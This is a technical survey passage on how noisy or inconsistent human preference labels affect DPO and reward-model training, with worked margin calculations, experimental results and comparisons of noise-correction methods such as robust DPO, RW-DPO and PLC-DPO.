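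An agreement rate doesn't determine an error rate, because raters can disagree without either making a mistake. Ignoring ties, if every pair has a right answer and each rater independently gets 12.6% of them wrong, two raters agree 78% of the time, either because both are right or because both are wrong. They also agree 78% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but, on every pair, 87.4% of people prefer the same response.

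Published noise rates have the same ambiguity. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites an estimate that 25% to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, are noise. An earlier paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), lists rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench questions and 15% to 34% for AI judges. Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy if it differs from a more trusted verdict, such as an expert's, so their figures can include near-ties and real disagreement as well as mistakes.

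To find unstable judgements, researchers need the same person's answers to the same or similar questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-identical items that one person had rated in two datasets, PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful prompts are. Both datasets use a scale from 0 to 100, and they counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

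One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version of the request 0. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had scored an identical response inconsistently. They judged that in 25 of these cases the content gave the rater no basis for a stable preference.

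These rates may overstate how often preference labels are wrong. Across all raters, only 19.9% of the PRISM pairs were inconsistent, which suggests that people who rated many similar items were steadier than the median rater. In four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs, one prompt really was more harmful, so some difference in score was correct. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. A changed score also doesn't necessarily reverse a choice. Someone who rates A at 80 and B at 40 still prefers A if A's score falls to 60.

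However, the instability was skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't cancel this skew. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

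### How a wrong label gains influence

In DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−m), where m is the implicit reward margin in favour of the response labelled better, so the weight shrinks as the policy learns to favour that response. Suppose the policy has learned to favour correct explanations over wrong ones, and a typical correctly labelled pair has a margin of 3, which gives it a weight of 0.05. A similar pair with the label reversed has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.95, about twenty times as much.

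At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong. Suppose that 10% of a group of similar pairs are mislabelled and that the policy treats the whole group alike. The right labels push the margin up with a total weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the wrong ones push it down with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. As the policy learns, the right labels lose weight and the wrong ones gain it. When the margin on correctly labelled pairs reaches 2.2, the totals are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the right labels and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the wrong ones, so they cancel and learning stops.

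This balance is also where the average loss is lowest. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the best margin for a pair as

m = ln( q / (1 − q) )

where q is the probability that the recorded label favours the first response. If many people label one pair and 90% choose the same response, the best margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. The formula gives the same answer whether the other 10% misclicked or really preferred the other response.

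Now suppose that raters prefer A with probability p, and that a fraction ε of labels are reversed at random. Then

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.74 and the best margin drops from 2.2 to 1.05. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the preference probability that DPO fits moves towards 0.5 in proportion to the flip rate, and concludes that DPO isn't noise-tolerant. But if the flips are random and affect fewer than half the labels, q stays on the same side of 0.5 as p, and the policy still learns which response is better.

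Even so, a smaller margin can change which response the policy writes. In the sky example, B starts 2 ahead of A in log-probability. With β = 1, a margin of 2.2 puts A ahead, while a margin of 1.05 leaves B ahead.

Label errors that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. Suppose that the poorer response is much longer in a fifth of the pairs, and that the raters skim and choose it 70% of the time. On the other pairs they mislabel only 5%. Overall, 18% of labels are wrong, but for the pairs with a long poor response the probability q of a correct label is 0.3, and the margin that minimizes the loss is −0.85. If the policy can tell these pairs apart from the rest, it learns to prefer the poor response, and more labels from the same raters make that preference more certain.

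### When each pair has one label

The margin of 2.2 applies when many people judge the same pair. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the observed share is 100% and the best margin is infinite. As the margin grows, the loss keeps falling but never reaches zero. It is 0.105 at a margin of 2.2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. The best margin is infinite for a pair that 99 raters in 100 would label the same way, but also for a near-tie and for the sky pair after the misclick.

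Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty then no longer restrains the policy. A developer can keep the policy close to the reference model by choosing a larger β if the difference in reward is finite, but no β is large enough if the difference is infinite. The best policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, even if the reference model gave it a high probability and the only evidence against it is one click.

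Training stops long before a margin becomes infinite, and the margins of different pairs don't move independently, because they depend on the same policy parameters. If the policy treats a mislabelled pair like nine similar correct ones, the balance at 2.2 applies and the policy learns the majority preference. If it can recognise the mislabelled pair by its wording, it can fit all ten labels, including the wrong one. The random-label test by Zhang and colleagues showed that DPO can memorise labels this way.

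IPO sets a finite target for the margin, but that alone doesn't seem to be enough to protect against wrong labels. Qu and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in a summarisation dataset and a dialogue dataset, then trained Llama 2 7B on them with IPO. GPT-5.1 compared the results with those of ordinary DPO trained on equally noisy labels. For all six combinations of dataset and noise level, IPO lost more comparisons than it won, winning between 10% and 18%. IPO may have done worse because a fixed target also restrains the policy on correctly labelled pairs, though different settings for either method could have changed the outcome.

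### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers need to know the true labels to measure the damage from wrong ones. Gao and colleagues trained a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the true labels. They used a 770-million-parameter policy to generate pairs of responses to summarisation and dialogue prompts, labelled the pairs with the gold model, corrupted the labels at a chosen rate and ran DPO. They then used the gold model to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the SFT model it had started from.

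Adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained policy still beat the SFT model more than half the time with 45% of labels wrong. With 50% wrong, which makes the labels random, training made the policy slightly worse.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise. The first reversed every label with the same probability, the second drew labels from a Bradley–Terry model, which concentrated errors in near-ties, and the third added random errors to the gold model's scores. All three did similar harm at equal noise rates. This is surprising, because reversing a near-tie should matter less than reversing a clear preference. But the three kinds become more alike at high rates. To make the Bradley–Terry labels wrong 45% of the time, the researchers had to make nearly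 every label close to a coin toss.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage with a larger β, but this mostly didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate. They take this as support for the argument about the KL penalty. It could also mean that a stronger penalty stopped the policy from learning from the right labels.

Im and Li offer an explanation of why the decline speeds up. When a fraction ε of labels is reversed, right and wrong labels partly cancel, and early in training the remaining push is proportional to 1 − 2ε. They find that the number of pairs needed to overcome random variation grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². By that formula, a flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many pairs as clean labels, 40% requires 25 times as many, and 45% requires 100 times as many. A dataset that is large enough at 30% can therefore be far too small at 45%. *Provably Robust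 DPO* (2024) reaches a compatible result for a loss that corrects for a known flip rate. The estimation error still grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 5 at a rate of 40%.

The number of pairs needed also depends on how clearly the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of example. Im and Li tested this with two of Anthropic's datasets of statements that express particular attitudes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to accept or reject the statements, using DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, with up to half the labels flipped. The average representations of positive and negative examples were 18.3 apart in the dataset about willingness to make acausal trades, and 5.1 apart in the one about desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the acausal trade dataset stayed steady until a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the safety dataset soon began to fall almost linearly.

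The separation depends on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both datasets better and tolerated more noise. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and did worst on both. The test measures only whether a model picks the right side of a simple distinction, which is easier than writing a good response. The theory also covers only short training, during which the loss stays close to its initial value. Wrong labels have not yet gained much extra weight at that stage, so the same amount of noise could do more harm in longer training.

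The results of a later experiment appear to conflict with this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studies flips whose probability depends on the pair and reports that the performance of DPO and its variant SimPO drops rapidly as flips become more common. The accuracy of the implicit reward fell more steeply on the dataset with the larger gap between chosen and rejected responses, but accuracy on that dataset was also much higher with clean labels, so it had further to fall. Accuracy on the better-separated data also eventually falls faster in Im and Li's results, because both curves have to reach 50% when half the labels are wrong.

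Results for random label flips are weak evidence about deliberate ones, because an attacker can choose which labels to reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that existing work on robustness mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the data.

### Whether a reward model copes better

A reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, so the best-fitting difference in reward is also ln 9 for a 90–10 split and infinite for a single label, and a contradictory pair gets the same twenty-fold weight. Any advantage of training a reward model must therefore come from something other than the loss formula.

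*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and flipped 30% of the labels. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A reward model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing, and if it kept 79%, it would be right only 55% of the time. The weakest result, for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, could be similarly close to guessing. The results at 93% to 95% do show tolerance to wrong labels.

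As the flip rate rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as expected from the formula for q. The models became less confident before they began to score the wrong responses higher. In the reinforcement-learning stage, smaller differences in reward have the same effect as a larger β, so the policy moves less. Shen and colleagues' results don't show that RLHF handles flipped labels better than DPO, because DPO's margins shrink in the same way and the study didn't train any policies.

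Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that reward models usually underfit in practice, so the differences between their rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. They suggest that DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. The random-label test is consistent with this, since the separate preference model memorised far less than DPO did. When a model treats similar pairs alike, nine correct labels can outweigh one wrong label.

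A developer can also test a separate reward model on held-out pairs before any policy learns from it, and can train several and average their scores to cancel some of the random error. A DPO policy's implicit reward can be tested the same way only after the policy is trained, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments its accuracy on that test was a poor predictor of the quality of the policy's responses. Neither testing nor averaging catches an error that the raters share. If they favour long answers, the held-out labels will have the same bias, and so will every model in the average.

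Reinforcement learning then amplifies whatever errors remain in the reward model. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good responses and the reward model scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest-scoring response will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. A policy that learns from the highest-scoring responses therefore learns the reward model's errors along with what it scores correctly. Offline DPO trains on the errors in its dataset, but it doesn't search for new ones.

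### The same noise offline and online

In the flipped-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO performed far worse than offline DPO when both used the same noisy dataset. But 45% of the labels were flipped, which made them nearly random, so the result doesn't show which method would perform better at the 20% or 30% noise more typical of real datasets.

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested lower rates of wrong labels, though only for online training. Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues for three rounds. The first round used the dataset's own pairs. In each later round, the policy generated new responses and a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled them. Fu and Xue flipped a fixed share of the labels in every round. The table gives each policy's percentage win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

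| Labels flipped | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Every round helped when no label flips were added. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the second round helped, but the third undid some or nearly all of its gain, so new responses didn't remove the problem. Fu and Xue blame using each round's policy as the reference model for the next, which carries its mistakes forward and lets the policy drift further. But the run without added flips updated the reference in the same way and kept improving, so this can't be the whole cause. The experiment has no offline run of equal length, so it doesn't show whether three passes over the original noisy pairs would have been better or worse.

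In principle, online training can correct a wrong label by collecting new ones, which offline training cannot do. After training on the mislabelled sky pair, the policy generates B more often, so B appears in more of the new pairs. If the judge is a person who is right 80% of the time, most of the new labels will go against B and outweigh the original mistake. Offline, the policy would train on the same wrong label on every pass, with no new evidence against it. But if the judge is a reward model trained on the mislabelled pair, it may score B higher again each time the policy generates it.

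## Corrections for label noise and what they assume

If a developer suspects that some labels are wrong but doesn't know which, she can change the loss to allow for errors, though she has to assume something about how they arise. The simplest corrections assume that every label has the same known probability of being wrong. Others try to identify the wrong labels, usually by checking each one against the policy's own margin.

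### A known flip rate

Let e be the share of reversed labels, and let L(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss on a pair with margin m. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the opposite label is L(−m). Conservative DPO and robust DPO combine these two losses:

Conservative DPO: (1 − e) · L(m) + e · L(−m)

Robust DPO: [ (1 − e) · L(m) − e · L(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed the conservative version in a 2023 note, and the robust version comes from *Provably Robust DPO*.

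For conservative DPO, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − (1 − e). With e = 0.1, the slope is zero at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Training raises margins below this value and lowers margins above it, so each pair has a finite target margin, as in IPO.

For robust DPO, the slope is

−[ (1 − e) · σ(−m) + e · σ(m) ] / (1 − 2e)

Both terms in the brackets are positive, so the slope is always negative and training always increases the margin. With e = 0.1, the slope's magnitude is 0.625 at a margin of 0 and never drops below 0.125. At a margin of 5, it is 0.13, about twenty times plain DPO's 0.007. The loss on a single pair has no minimum, so training keeps increasing the margin just as persistently when the label is wrong as when it is right.

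This makes sense only as an average over many labels. Suppose the policy gives ten similar pairs the same margin m in favour of the better response, and nine labels are correct and one is reversed. The nine correct labels push m up with a total strength of 9 · [0.9σ(−m) + 0.1σ(m)] / 0.8, and the reversed label pushes it down with [0.9σ(m) + 0.1σ(−m)] / 0.8. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the σ(m) terms and leaves 10σ(−m), which is the push that ten correct labels would give under plain DPO.

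Conservative DPO doesn't undo the effect of flips in this way. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the better response in a group of similar pairs, so the best margin with clean labels is 2.2. Random flips then reverse 10% of the labels, leaving 82% in favour of the better response.

| Loss, with e = 0.1 | Best margin if the policy treats the pairs alike | Best margin if it fits each recorded label separately |
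|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5 | Infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Robust DPO | 2.2 | Infinite |

Robust DPO restores the original margin. Conservative DPO further shrinks a margin already reduced by flipped labels, but it limits how strongly the policy can memorise any one label.

Robust DPO also needs the right value of e. In the same group of pairs, setting e to 5% gives a best margin of 1.8. Setting it to 18% or more makes the best margin infinite, because every minority label is then counted as an error.

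Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested robust DPO and conservative DPO, giving each the true flip rate. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them. A reward model then compared each trained model's responses with those of a baseline trained by plain DPO on the original labels. Averaged over the three flip rates, the win rate against this baseline was 40.7% for plain DPO on the flipped labels, 45.3% for robust DPO and 36.8% for conservative DPO. The extra shrinkage may explain why conservative DPO did worse than no correction.

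### When error rates differ between pairs

Developers rarely know the flip rate, and it may vary from pair to pair. Several methods try to allow for this:

- Dr.DPO (2024) uses distributionally robust optimisation. It hedges against a worst case among possible versions of the noise, so it doesn't need a known flip rate.
- *ROPO* combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering. It repeatedly gives the pairs new weights and drops the most suspicious ones, but it can't reverse a label.
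- FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses logistic regression to predict the chance of a flip from features of the pair. According to Luo and colleagues, its estimates are reliable only if this model of the errors is correct.

Luo and colleagues give each pair its own reliability weight w, the chance that the recorded label matches the true preference. In their method, RW-DPO, the probability of the recorded label is

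w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this. With w = 1, the pair trains as in DPO. With w = ½, the probability is ½ whatever the margin, so the pair has no effect. With w = 0, the pair trains as if its label were reversed.

Without a penalty on the weights, training could discount any label the policy failed to fit. The penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. Training begins with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. The weight update divides each margin by a measure of how widely the margins vary. In the language-model experiment, a pair kept its full weight unless this scaled margin was below −0.85. At −2, the weight would settle at about 0.64. No weight could fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO reduced the influence of suspicious labels without reversing any.

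Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *PORT* that weighting whole pairs is too coarse, because a bad response can contain good passages and a good one can contain mistakes. If a rater wrongly marks "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as it is the largest city" as better, the main error is in the word "Sydney". PORT gives each token position its own weight. It ranks the tokens in a batch by their probability under the policy, then compares the ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens at each position. An unusually high rank for a rejected token is a sign of possible noise, and PORT uses the gap to limit the influence of suspect positions. But the two responses may have different structures, so tokens at the same position may be unrelated.

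### How PLC-DPO reverses a label

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts labels into three cases: clean, flipped and tied. Training should reinforce clean labels, reverse flipped ones and keep the margins of tied pairs near zero. Every margin starts at zero and so provides no information about the labels, which is why the default recipe uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training.

After that, PLC-DPO standardises each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result, z, determines how much weight each case gets:

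- clean: proportional to exp(z / 0.55)
- flipped: proportional to exp(−z / 0.55)
- tied: proportional to exp(−|z| / 1.15)

Each case also has a fixed starting weight, and the calculations here assume the three are equal. Training then mixes three losses in these proportions, using L(m) for the clean case, L(−m) for the flipped case and log(1 + e^|m|) for the tied case. The tied loss is lowest at a margin of zero. Training treats the weights as constants during each update, so the policy can't lower its loss just by reclassifying a pair.

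Finally, PLC-DPO blends this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss. The more clearly one case dominates, the larger the mixture's share, up to 85%. Once the correction has reached full strength, the total loss divides up as follows:

| Standardised margin z | Loss for the recorded label | Loss for the reversed label | Tie loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 53% | 37% | 10% |
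| −1 | 26% | 70% | 5% |

Because z measures distance from the average margin, PLC-DPO can treat a label as doubtful even when the policy's margin supports it. If the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a z of −0.5, so more than a third of its loss favours the reversed label. RW-DPO avoids this by not subtracting the average. With equal starting weights in PLC-DPO, the tied case never outweighs both of the others. A pair with an exactly average margin has equal weights for all three cases, so PLC-DPO falls back on plain DPO for it.

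### What PLC-DPO's results show

Cho, Ahn and Yun compared six methods against plain DPO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using the labels as published. A reward model judged the responses. PLC-DPO had the highest average win rate, 60.5%, and the next best method had 55.5%.

| Method | All 57 | HH-Golden | UltraFeedback | ORPO-mix | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5 | 74.3 | 60.7 | 50.2 | 50.6 |
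| "rDPO" | 55.5 | 78.9 | 45.4 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| Dr.DPO | 50.3 | 52.7 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| γ-PO | 49.7 | 51.2 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| RE-PO | 49.2 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| *ROPO* | 46.7 | 39.0 | 59.6 | 48.9 | 34.6 |

A score of 50 means a method did no better than plain DPO. RE-PO estimates how far to trust each label, and γ-PO varies the target margin from pair to pair. Neither of them improved on plain DPO overall, and Dr.DPO didn't either. In a separate set of 21 comparisons, conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO 18 times.

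It isn't clear which method "rDPO" is. The list of baselines cites a paper on length-regularised DPO, which discourages long answers and doesn't account for wrong labels, while the discussion of earlier work cites *Provably Robust DPO*. Either way, its second place depends entirely on HH-Golden, since it lost to plain DPO on the other three datasets.

PLC-DPO had its biggest advantage on HH-Golden, a dataset that replaces the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogues with better ones. The dataset's labels should rarely be wrong, so correcting wrong labels can hardly explain the advantage. PLC-DPO may also help by restraining the policy in some other way.

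Tests with artificially flipped labels are more direct. On the original Nectar and ORPO-mix labels, PLC-DPO was about equal to DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, it beat DPO trained on the same data in 72.3% of comparisons on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix. *ROPO* did almost as well, at 69.3% and 68.7%, but it won only 25.9% on the original Nectar labels. Filtering seems to work when many labels are wrong, but it can do a lot of harm when few are.

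Cho, Ahn and Yun also removed parts of the method one at a time and reported the results on four benchmarks where the differences were clearest. The average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without reversal, to 57.6% without the tie loss, and to 48.9% without the warm-up period and the confidence rule.

### When the policy checks its own labels

When the policy's preference differs from the label, either may be wrong. Plain DPO always trains toward the label and gives the pair a large weight. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO rely partly on the policy's preference, so they can turn the policy's mistakes into training data (*self-confirmation*).

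In the sky example, suppose that training on other pairs has taught the policy to favour short, confident answers, so it now favours B over A. The label correctly ranks A above B, but the margin is negative. PLC-DPO may then train the policy to favour B even more, instead of using the pair to correct the mistake. This lowers the margin further and makes the label look even more likely to be wrong.

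In Cho, Ahn and Yun's experiments with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight given to the possibility that a label was flipped (the flip weight) was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unaltered one 73% of the time. Extending the plain-DPO stage from 7% to 30% of training hardly changed this figure, so early mistakes don't seem to have become entrenched. On unaltered pairs, the flip weight also tended to be higher where a separate reward model disagreed with the label.

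Another of their tests is less reassuring. They swapped the labels on hard pairs and report that the average flip weight over *all* pairs rose with the share swapped, from 0.27 to 0.47. But the extra weight often went to the wrong pairs:

| Hard pairs swapped | Average flip weight, swapped pairs | Average flip weight, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
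| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 |

When up to 20% of the pairs were swapped, the swapped pairs looked less suspicious than the others. The policy may have learned the wrong labels, so its margins came to agree with them. The other pairs may also contain natural errors, so some of their flip weight could be justified.

Luo and colleagues reached a similar result when they ran PLC-DPO on their randomly flipped data. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of its correction, the same shares that chance would give. RW-DPO placed 26%, 43% and 51% of its correction on the flipped pairs, but it lowered the weight of only about 30% of them, along with 11% to 13% of the correct pairs. The researchers measured this on the final policies, so PLC-DPO may have been more accurate earlier in training. Their model was also small, and Cho, Ahn and Yun find that PLC-DPO works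 better on larger models.

Despite this difference in accuracy, the two methods performed about equally well. Averaged over the three flip rates, PLC-DPO won 54.0% of comparisons with DPO trained on the original labels, and RW-DPO won 54.1%. Both also beat this baseline when trained on the original labels, with 53.8% and 52.8%. A high win rate on noisy data is therefore not good evidence that a method has identified the incorrect labels.

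### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, which is the easiest kind of error to correct. Luo and colleagues ran simulations in which each response had numerical features and the true preference was known. Random flips shrank the margins that DPO learned but hardly changed which features it favoured, and the corrections mainly restored the margins to their earlier size.

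When raters make the same mistake repeatedly, the policy learns it. The raters who skim, for example, choose the poorer response 70% of the time when it is much longer. On those pairs, the margin in favour of the better response that minimises plain DPO's loss is −0.85. Robust DPO with e = 0.18, the overall share of wrong labels, lowers this to −1.5, because it treats the 30% of labels that are correct as partly noise and corrects towards the majority label, which is wrong on these pairs.

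Methods that rely on the policy's margin have the same problem. The wrong labels on these pairs have a margin of 0.85 and the correct ones have a margin of −0.85, so the correct labels look like the mistakes. If PLC-DPO reversed the correct labels, the data would have none left to counter the raters' bias.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested errors of this kind. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues after flipping labels according to response length, which made shorter responses look better. The table shows how often the policy's implicit reward ranked test pairs correctly.

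| Labels flipped by length | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr.DPO helped a great deal at a 10% flip rate, but from 20% upwards it did worse than both plain DPO and guessing. This is probably because once enough labels favour short responses, the labels that contradict this pattern look like the noise. With *random* flips, Dr.DPO beat DPO at every rate.

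GAPO, the researchers' own method, uses a different signal. It briefly shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers a batch's average margin fastest, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop most. GAPO worked better than Dr.DPO, but at 40% noise it was no better than plain DPO. Its weights are also only a rough guide to which labels are wrong. In a test with 20% random flips, 70% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had correct labels.

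These results come from one small model and measure how well the policy ranks responses, which can differ from how well it writes them. DPO's score was lower at 10% than at 20%, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. But theory also predicts that patterned errors are harder to correct. Luo and colleagues point out that errors linked to a feature can skew the DPO policy that RW-DPO starts from and stays close to. In their simulations of such errors, no method recovered the true preference when 40% of labels were wrong.

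FA-DPO could in principle include length among the features that predict a flip. But if raters keep choosing shorter answers, the labels alone can't show whether the raters are skimming or prefer short answers. To find out, a developer needs other evidence, such as a small set of carefully checked labels.

### Flipped or nearly tied?

Even without systematic bias, a single surprising label could come from a labeling mistake or from a near-tie. The correct margin is large and in the opposite direction if the label was a mistake, but close to zero if the two options were nearly tied. Reversing the label of a near-tie replaces one arbitrary preference with another.

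Suppose that a developer somehow knows the true difference in reward between A and B, and also knows that 10% of labels are flipped at random. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a label against the better response is a flip:

| True difference in reward | Share of raters who prefer the worse response | Chance that a label for the worse response is a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 15% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
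| 3 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |

A surprising label points to a mistake only when one response is much better than the other. For a close pair, it is most likely an ordinary difference of opinion. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flipped label in a dataset with one label per pair requires reward differences that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, every difference would have to be about 10, so large that only about one rater in 20,000 would prefer the worse response.

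In practice, the developer has to estimate the true differences from the same noisy labels. Flipped labels on close pairs look like ordinary disagreement, so they distort any estimate of how strong people's preferences are.

PLC-DPO's separate tie case doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Cho, Ahn and Yun used a policy trained on the original UltraFeedback labels to check how the method would classify pairs with equally scored responses. The average tie weight was 0.094 on these pairs and 0.084 on the others. The flip weight differed more, at 0.194 on the equally scored pairs and 0.127 on the others, so the method partly treated ties as flips. On a dataset with several human labels per pair, the average tie weight rose from 0.081 when raters were unanimous to 0.100 when "tie" was their most common answer. The order is right, but the difference is far too small to classify individual pairs.

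More raters would show how divided the labels are, but not whether the division comes from real disagreement or from mistakes. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, about 74% of labels will favor A, just as they would if 74% of people preferred A and nobody made a mistake. Asking the same people again can distinguish the two cases, as long as their preferences are stable.

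## What a win-or-loss label leaves out

Even if a developer corrected every mistaken label in a dataset, each label would still record only which response won. Correcting a dangerous error and slightly smoothing the wording would each count as one win, but a developer who can't improve everything needs to know which improvement matters more.

### Strength, frequency and certainty

*Preference strength* is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the difference between the two responses' utilities, where a utility is a hidden quality score like the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. Strengths help predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If X is better than Y by 0.2 and better than Z by 3, then Y is better than Z by 2.8. If the labels recorded only that X beat Y and Z, we couldn't tell which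 of those two is better.

It is easy to confuse strength with choice frequency, the share of people who would choose the response, or with one annotator's certainty about the answer. Some invented pairs show how the three can differ:

| Pair | How much better is the better response? | How many people would choose it? | How sure is one annotator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer with and without an obvious spelling mistake | Slightly | Nearly everyone | Very sure |
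| Accurate and dangerously wrong medical advice | Enormously | Nearly everyone | Very sure |
| Two long proofs, one with a hidden fatal error | A great deal | Perhaps 60% | Unsure |
| A one-line answer and a full explanation | Depends on the reader | About half choose each | Very sure |

The spelling and medical cases come from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). The stakes are very different, but nearly everyone would choose the same response in each case, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same difference in reward. The differences are equal because reward learning, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it, fits scores to how often a population would choose each response.

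Knowing for certain that an annotator prefers one response doesn't establish how strong that preference is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes annotators' answers that strongly signal a stable preference from those that give a partial signal or none. An answer about a spelling mistake can be a very strong signal of a preference even when the annotator cares very little about the mistake.

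### A landslide and a near-tie

Most datasets don't even record how often raters chose each response. Suppose 95 of 100 raters would choose the same response in one pair, and 55 of 100 would in another. If the dataset contained all 100 answers for each pair, the best DPO margin would be ln(95/5), or about 2.9, for the first pair and ln(55/45), or about 0.2, for the second. With β = 1, training would multiply the odds of the more popular response by 19 in the first pair and by only 1.2 in the second.

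With one label per pair, DPO receives the same signal from a landslide and a near-tie, since every pair starts with the same weight. The near-tie's label also has a 45% chance of favouring the less popular response, in which case DPO trains towards that response just as strongly. Among 1,000 landslides and 1,000 near-ties, about 50 landslide labels and 450 near-tie labels would go against the majority.

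### The impossibility theorem

*Ordinal* data show only which option is preferred, while *cardinal* data also show by how much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that relies only on ordinal comparisons can always choose the best available model.

A win-or-loss label doesn't record how much better the winning response is. In one example, two models are compared on three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better on the other two, by 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall because its advantage of 100 is larger than model B's total advantage of 0.4.

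Now imagine another developer, who is building a tool for writing fiction and values the medical correction at only 0.3. This developer should choose model B, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. Yet both developers would label all three pairs identically. In general terms, the argument runs:

1. A developer has consistent preferences between whole models, which depend on how well each model answers every prompt.
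2. Each label compares two responses to the same prompt and records only which one the developer prefers.
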